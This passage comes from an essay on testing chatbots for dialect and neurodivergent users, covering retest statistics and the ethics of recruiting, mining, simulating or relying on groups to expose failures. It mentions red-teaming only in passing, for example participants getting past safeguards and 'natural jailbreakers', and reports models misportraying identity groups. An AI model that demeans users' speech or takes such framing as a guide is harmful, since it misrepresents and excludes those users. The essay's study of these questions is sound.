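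That reward came from a catalogue of grammatical features that linguists have recorded in each variety, but using more of them does not make a text sound natural. For example, one Qwen3-8B answer in "Northern British English" recommended decisions that "align with me core values".

The evidence about how the answers sounded is limited. People judged only Llama-3.1-8B's answers, with two raters per variety, and the raters of Australian English hardly agreed with each other. The raters judged which answer was more dialectal, not which one they would prefer to receive. Painter and colleagues argue that users should at least have the option of an answer in their own variety. The linguists who advised on *DialectLLM* thought that models should understand dialect features but avoid reproducing up to 90% of those in the same catalogue. For a food-safety chatbot, understanding dialect is more urgent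 than writing in it. Its users should decide whether it also writes in dialect, and the test should score dialect writing separately.

#### Measuring the improvement

A retest needs new questions from writers whose messages were not used in the repair. It should also include standard English, because Painter and colleagues' models got worse at some standard tasks.

Suppose that after the repair, the gap falls from 6 points to 2 on 400 new pairs. Both measurements are uncertain, so the 95% interval for the 4-point improvement runs from about −1 to 9, and the repair may have done nothing. Running the old and new versions of the chatbot on the same new pairs would usually give a more precise estimate, for the same reason that pairing the styles did.

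Showing that a gap has closed takes more data than showing that it exists. The department might decide beforehand to accept a gap of up to 2 points in either direction. With a flip rate of 14%, it would need about 1,350 pairs for the whole confidence interval to fall within that range, even if the measured gap were zero.

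## The ethics of using groups as test instruments

Testing a chatbot with real users depends on people whose messages make it fail. These people get a better chatbot if the developer fixes the faults, but otherwise they have only supplied failures for someone else to use. A person or group is used as a test instrument when testers value them only for the failures that their way of communicating exposes. Whether this is happening depends on how the testers obtained their language, what they agreed to and who benefits.

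### Four ways to obtain unusual messages

A tester can recruit people who write unusually, analyze their past conversations, simulate them with a model, or release a product and let them find its faults without being asked.

To compare simulated users with real ones, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people for their way of speaking. A laboratory could go further and recruit a group as adversarial testers, solely in the hope that their everyday messages would make a model fail in ways that professional attackers would not think of.

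The study of delusional conversations by Moore and colleagues is a documented case of mining. The researchers had approval from their institution's ethics board and received the logs from users or their families. The support group that passed on some of the logs had the users' consent and removed identifying details first. The researchers decided not to release the logs in full.

Even with this care, a reader who remembers the news coverage might recognise some participants, because the paper describes each participant's conversations and some had already told their stories to journalists. Somebody else must have given permission to use the final log of the participant who died by suicide. Paraphrasing public posts, as Carik and colleagues did, makes the writers harder to trace, but it doesn't replace asking for their permission.

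Using a model to simulate how a group communicates is also well documented. It takes up nobody's time and doesn't have to expose anyone's messages, but the model's output then stands in for the group's own words.

The fourth practice, letting users find the faults, seldom looks like testing. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that users already do much of the work that makes machine learning products usable, often without consent, credit or pay. Their examples include solving the picture puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human, and compensating for a chatbot's failures.

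### Kant on using people

In 1785, Immanuel Kant wrote that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". *Never Merely as a Means*, an article about consent in Kant's ethics, divides this formula into a positive duty to treat people as ends and a negative duty never to use them merely as means. The formula allows us to use people as long as we don't treat them merely as means. *Treating Persons as Means*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of waiters using customers to earn tips and customers using waiters to get a meal.

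Kant's example of merely using someone is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. He argued that the lender cannot agree to this treatment or share the borrower's purpose. Philosophers have developed both claims into tests of whether someone is merely being used.

#### Shared purpose

The immediate purpose is the one that matters. The borrower may ultimately want to cure cancer, which the lender would support, but the borrower's immediate purpose is to get money without repaying it. Similarly, a laboratory that tells testers they are helping to make AI safe for everyone has described only its ultimate purpose. Its immediate purpose may be to collect messages that make the model fail, and whether testers can share that purpose depends on what the laboratory does with the messages.

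According to one interpretation in *Treating Persons as Means*, people cannot share a purpose if achieving it would defeat another aim they are unwilling to give up. On this view, a tester who wants a chatbot to understand her can share in a search for failures that leads to repairs, but not in one that leads to a filter that blocks anyone who writes as she does.

This test is too strict for some cases. Two players in a tournament both want to win, so neither can adopt the other's aim, yet neither wrongs the other by playing fairly. Conflicting aims are therefore a warning sign, but they do not prove that a tester has acted wrongly.

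#### Consent

According to Onora O'Neill, a person uses others merely as means if those people have no chance to prevent it by refusing. Deception removes that chance, because nobody can refuse a plan they don't know about. If a laboratory advertises a study of everyday conversation but secretly counts how often each participant gets past the model's safeguards, it fails O'Neill's test even if every participant signed a consent form.

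Kleingeld adds the condition that a person who wants to use others must be committed, as a matter of principle, to doing so only if they actually consent. A company that asked customers for permission to study their conversations, but intended to go ahead whatever they answered, would fail this condition even with the customers who said yes.

Actual consent is not always necessary. A doctor may have to give an unconscious patient an experimental treatment because nothing else could save the patient's life. But chatbot tests are rarely so urgent that there is no time to ask for consent.

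Consent may not be enough either. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for the education of a poor woman's children if she becomes his slave. Even if she understands the offer and he does not threaten her, many people would say that he uses her merely as a means, because he takes unfair advantage of her poverty. A chatbot test would have far milder terms, but people who struggle to find work might still accept low pay and no say over the results because they have few alternatives, and their consent would not make those terms fair.

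#### Logs and releases

According to *Treating Persons as Means*, it is an open question whether using information about people, such as their social media activity, counts as using the people themselves. If it does, mining conversations without consent is hard to defend on Kantian grounds. Mining could still be wrong even if it does not, since Kant held that we can wrong people without using them, for example by showing contempt for them.

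On one account, a company uses people only if it intends their presence or participation to help achieve a goal. A company that releases a chatbot knowing it will fail some dialect speakers, but expecting nothing from them, does not use them in this sense, though it may still be guilty of neglect. If the company skips its own tests because it expects these speakers' complaints to reveal the faults, it is using them without their permission.

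### Fair selection in the Belmont Report

Consent helps to settle whether a willing person may take part, but not whom the tester should approach. A US commission on research ethics considered both questions and set out three principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979): respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and securing the most benefit for the least risk), and justice in who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits.

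Respect requires that people receive adequate information, understand it and agree voluntarily. The commission held that researchers must adapt the information to the people they recruit and make sure those people understand it. A study that selects people for their unusual communication and then gives them eight pages of legal prose to read would fail this requirement.

Full disclosure could spoil this kind of test, because people who learn that their literal style makes the model fail may exaggerate it, or hide it as some do in daily life. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure only if it is necessary, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards where appropriate. A laboratory could meet these conditions by telling participants at the start that it is looking for failures, and at the end which features of style it counted.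 A laboratory that hid the search for failures to make recruitment easier would not meet them.

#### Who bears the burden

The commission had real abuses in mind when it wrote about justice. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, research subjects were mostly poor patients on hospital wards, while private patients received most of the benefit. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural Black men in the United States, although the disease is not confined to that population. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

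Chatbot tests carry much smaller risks, but the commission's test for fair selection still applies. Researchers should choose a group for reasons directly related to the problem they are studying, never because its members are easy to find or manipulate. A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot serves autistic customers has to involve autistic customers. If the bank wants odd messages to help protect the chatbot against fraudsters, it can recruit anyone who writes oddly. Recruiting only autistic people for this purpose would place a burden on them that others could share, while most of the benefit went to other people.

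The Belmont Report also calls for researchers to consider whether they need human subjects at all. This supports testing models with reworded prompts first, since that will reveal many faults without exposing anyone to them.

The report covers biomedical and behavioural research, and the commission expressly declined to set policy on social experiments. US rules based on the commission's work mainly cover research that the federal government funds or regulates, so a company testing its own chatbot may never have to submit its tests to an ethics board.

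### Fault-finding as unpaid work

If a company relies on users to discover faults, the people it serves worst do a disproportionate share of that work. In the earlier example, 10% of users write in a dialect and get wrong answers three times as often as everyone else. If all users send the same number of messages, the dialect speakers receive a quarter of the wrong answers.

They may also have little influence on what the company fixes. If speakers of standard English report one wrong answer in 20 and dialect speakers only one in 100, perhaps because they expect nothing to change, only 6% of the reports will come from dialect speakers. A company that ranks faults by the number of complaints would then give low priority to the faults that dialect speakers encounter, so releasing a product to find its faults is a poor way to test it as well as an unfair one.

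Sloane and colleagues propose that companies recognise participation as work by asking for consent, offering a way to opt out, and paying people who take part. This would be demanding to apply to every click that improves a product, but it is easier when a company deliberately relies on a particular group to find faults, because the company knows what it wants from them and can pay for it.

The researchers also warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for the sake of appearances. They distinguish short consultations from lasting partnerships that give people real influence, and doubt that a profit-seeking company can easily sustain such a partnership. Their paper offers arguments and examples but no measurements, so it cannot establish how common participation-washing is. It suggests checking whether the participants could have changed any decision.

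Some disability scholars describe disabled people as expert designers of everyday life. On this view, a disabled tester who has found a way round a chatbot's faults can offer a solution as well as report the problem. Researchers who record only the failures miss that knowledge, and it is unfair to use the tester's solution without credit or payment.

### Imitating a group instead of asking it

Simulation spares people this work, but the results can misrepresent them. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers told the models to speak from the perspective of, for instance, a woman living in America. They ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard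 Vicuna Uncensored 7B in July and August 2023, and all four models have since been superseded.

#### Speaking as an outsider would

Wang and colleagues collected two kinds of human answer. Some people spoke as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. If a model's answers are closer to the imitations, it is portraying the group as outsiders do. The researchers expected models to do this because online text seldom states who wrote it. When a text does mention that somebody is blind, the writer is often a sighted person talking about blind people.

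One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border", though a blind person's opinion on immigration need not have anything to do with eyesight.

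These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the six measures use the same answers and so are not independent tests. A model's answers can also be closer to outsiders' imitations and still differ from them considerably. The groups included people with attention deficit disorders, but the paper does not name them among those the models misportrayed most consistently, so we cannot assume the result applies to neurodivergent people in general.

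White people had the highest count, so this kind of error also affects groups that are not disadvantaged. Wang and colleagues argue that it does more harm to groups that others have historically spoken for. For example, they cite research that simulated blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who do not get around the way blind people do. They also note that the medical treatments relatives and carers favour have often taken priority over the inclusion and reduced stigma that autistic people want.

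#### Too few kinds of person

The models' answers also varied less than people's. Participants placed their own answers on five-point scales, and a model classified the simulated answers on the same scales. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only about three of the five points. Models often wrote as though every non-binary person's main difficulty was others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants described a range of pronouns and experiences.

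Raising GPT-4's temperature until its wording was as varied as people's made it produce nonsense, and its range of meanings was still narrower than theirs. This matters for testing because rare habits cause some of the failures testers are looking for, and fifty simulated users who all write like the same person would not expose those failures.

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will have the same faults as long as developers train them to reproduce the most likely online text. They didn't test that prediction, and they make no claim about training that links texts to their writers' identities. Their ethical objection doesn't depend entirely on accuracy, because even if a model imitated a group perfectly, the person who wrote the prompt would still decide who speaks for that group.

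#### When simulation is defensible

A simulation is easier to defend if it supplements human participants or spares them from distressing material. The ethics also depend on whether the test needs identities at all. In the same study, GPT-4 produced at least as wide a range of ideas when given random personal details or a political leaning as when given a race, gender, age or disability. A tester who only wants variety can therefore ask for brief, angry or rambling messages without claiming that any group writes that way.

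Simulation is also defensible when researchers want to learn about the model. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had GPT-4o-mini play four people working together, one of them autistic. They ran the simulation 120 times and then interviewed the characters. The model tended to portray the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for making allowances. It treated the difficulty as the autistic character's problem, contrary to the idea of a double empathy problem, in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other.

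Park and colleagues present this as evidence of GPT-4o-mini's assumptions, so the simulation's inaccuracy is part of their finding. They also say that studies testing whether a model can accurately simulate a population should include members of that population.

The study with 1,200 personas shows how hard it is to separate the two purposes. Truong and colleagues reported features of writing to avoid stigmatising groups, but they also describe the lowest-scoring personas as mostly "less than high school-educated", "teenager" or "elderly". Although no elderly person wrote any of the test, a reader could easily conclude that elderly people write badly for chatbots.

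### Harms that outlast the test

People who consent to a test accept its risks for themselves, but the results can also affect others who write in similar ways and did not consent.

Security teams naturally try to block attacks. If a laboratory labels autistic testers' ordinary messages as attacks and adds them to a filter's training data, the filter may learn to block other people who write like them. The same messages would go to a team that tries to make the model understand them if they were labelled "misunderstood requests". Safety filters already flag some dialects too often, and this mistake could make that problem worse.

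Reports on failures can also turn into lists of suspicious traits. Moore and colleagues published their 28 codes and the software that applies them, which lets other researchers repeat the analysis. They warn that many of the coded behaviours also occur in conversations without delusions, so nobody should use the codes to classify a conversation as delusional. They recommend using the software for broad statistics or to choose conversations for a person to read. A company could ignore this advice and treat every affectionate or mystical message as a symptom.

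#### Guessing a diagnosis from style

Someone who reads that autistic people send very literal messages might start guessing who is autistic. Suppose that 3% of users are autistic, and that 30% of autistic users and 10% of other users write very literally. The probability that a very literal writer is autistic is then

(0.03 × 0.30) ÷ (0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 0.085

Guessing that users are autistic because they write literally would be wrong for more than nine out of ten of them, even though literal writing is three times as common among autistic users as among others. It would also miss 70% of autistic users.

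A correct guess can also do harm, because it reveals something the user may have chosen to keep private. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts health data in a special category, which organisations may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. A diagnosis inferred from writing style may fall under this rule once an organisation records it against an identifiable person. A tester can usually avoid the problem by recording that a message was literal without guessing why.

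#### Distress to testers

People who look for failures also have to read them. A tester with little schooling might receive a reply in mock broken English, like some that Claude 3 Opus has written. Testing how a chatbot responds to despair may require people to describe their own despair. Even harmless misunderstandings can be wearing for testers who already deal with them all day and then have to provoke more.

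Simulated users can find many of the worst replies first, so fewer people have to see them. Testers who do see them need warnings, breaks and someone to talk to, and they should be able to stop without losing their pay.

### The case for testing anyway

Keeping a group out of testing does not protect it from a bad chatbot. If a service answers 10 million messages a day and 1% of them come from a group with a 6% error rate, that group receives 6,000 wrong answers daily. If 40 testers encounter 200 failures between them and the company then halves the error rate, the group would receive 3,000 fewer wrong answers every day.

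The Belmont Report supports this argument up to a point. It says that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. It also says that denying people the freedom to act on their own considered judgements shows a lack of respect. Many autistic adults may want to test a chatbot because they use it, need the money or enjoy finding faults. A researcher who excludes them for their own good would be making a decision that they should make themselves.

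Inclusive design gives a further reason. Designers have often learned from people whom a standard product serves badly, in ways that helped others too. Dropped kerbs built for wheelchair users also help people pushing prams. A chatbot that can handle digressive messages would also help anyone who is tired or upset.

The objections to simulation strengthen the case for recruiting people. If a model portrays blind people as sighted people imagine them, a developer who wants to know how blind people use a chatbot has to ask blind people.

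These are good reasons to test with the people concerned, but they do not justify testing on any terms. The group benefits only if the company fixes the failures it finds. The comparison with the dropped kerb also depends on this, because wheelchair users themselves benefited from the kerb. If a company uses the failures a group reveals only to improve the chatbot for other people, the group bears the burden of testing without benefiting from it.

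Some philosophers, though not Kant, accept that the duty not to use people merely as means can give way when enough is at stake, as when using one person without consent would save a million from nuclear war. A defender could also appeal to this kind of exception, but it is only needed when respecting people would prevent the good result. A laboratory can ask its testers for permission, pay them properly and still find the model's faults.

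### Forty autistic adults

Suppose a laboratory recruits 40 autistic adults to test its chatbot. Each spends ten hours with it and sends 100 messages, and 200 of the 4,000 messages lead to serious failures. The laboratory could take what it needs from the participants and give little back, or it could run the test in a way it could defend to them.

| | Extractive version | Defensible version |
|---|---|---|
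| Purpose given to participants | "Making AI better for neurodivergent people" | Finding and repairing failures that affect autistic users |
| Consent | One signature covers any future use | Separate choices about testing, training and publication |
| Pay | $12 an hour | The same rate as other outside testers, here $60 an hour |
| Publication | Participants must keep silent and do not see the results | Participants comment on a draft and may speak about their experience |
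| Repair | Only failures that attackers could exploit | A budget and date for repairs, followed by a retest |
| Reporting | "Autistic users as natural jailbreakers" | Features of messages, with any group result given alongside the variation within the group |

In the extractive version, everyone knows they are testing a chatbot and nobody forces them to take part, but the stated purpose is misleading. The laboratory fixes the 30 failures that might help an attacker, leaves the other 170 and uses all the messages to train a filter. Participants who wanted a better chatbot could not share the goal of making one that blocks them.

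#### Choosing the participants

Even a defensible study needs a reason for recruiting autistic people. Researchers who only want very literal messages could ask anyone who writes that way. If they want to know whether a chatbot serves its autistic users, their sample should include autistic people who are terse, chatty, blunt or very polite.

Autistic people should also help plan the test, since they may disagree with the researchers about what counts as a failure. A participant might want a blunt answer that the researchers consider rude.

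#### Consent and withdrawal

Participants should be able to choose separately whether their messages are used for testing and for training, because training is harder to undo. The laboratory can delete a message from its test set at any time, but it cannot easily remove the message's influence from a model it has already trained. Participants need to know this before they agree to training, and those who refuse should still be able to take part in the test.

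#### Pay

Wang and colleagues paid people $12 an hour to answer their questions. At that rate, wages for the 400-hour test come to $4,800, compared with $24,000 at a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour. The extra $19,200 is a small sum for a company that develops large models. If other testers earn $60 an hour for finding the same kind of fault, paying autistic testers less would need a justification.

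The Belmont Report warns that an excessive reward can unduly influence someone's decision to take part, especially if they are vulnerable. Paying the going rate is not excessive, but paying a bonus each time the model fails would be unwise. It would encourage participants to exaggerate their style, which would spoil the data, and to continue with conversations that upset them.

#### Publication

Participants should be able to correct descriptions of themselves and withdraw quotations before publication. They should not be able to veto the findings, because the public also has an interest in knowing how the chatbot performs. If the people with the most embarrassing failures withdraw all their messages, the published failure rate will be too low, so researchers should report how many messages are missing.

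The laboratory should also accept limits on its own control. It could commit in advance to publishing the failure rate, whatever it is. Otherwise, participants might each give ten hours to a test whose results no one outside the laboratory ever sees.

#### Repair

A laboratory can promise to set aside money for repairs, to attempt them by a certain date, and to tell users about faults that remain. It can't honestly promise to fix every fault, because some repairs may have to wait for a new model and others could make the chatbot worse for somebody else. It should also pay for a retest. Inviting the original participants back would let them judge whether the repair solved the problem they reported.

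#### Features and groups

The overall failure rate is 5%, but the rate for hardly any of the participants is close to that. Suppose 600 of the messages state a problem without asking a question, such as "The refrigerator stopped last night. The milk is warm." The chatbot fails on 150 of these (25%) and on only 50 of the other 3,400 (1.5%). Twelve participants wrote 540 of the 600. If the chatbot fails on each kind of message at the same rate for everyone, it fails on about 12% of the messages from those 12 participants and about 2% of the messages from the other 28.

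Reporting that autistic users cause failures in 5% of messages would therefore mislead readers about both sets of participants. If researchers instead reported that the chatbot fails on messages without an explicit question, engineers would know what to fix.

Leaving groups out of a report altogether would hide whether the chatbot serves autistic people worse than others. If it does, they need to know the size of the gap to demand a fix. The laboratory can record who is autistic, with consent, and publish the gap together with how much results vary among participants. If the gap remains after the chatbot has learned to handle messages without questions, there is some other cause to find, and the participants are well placed to suggest where to look.
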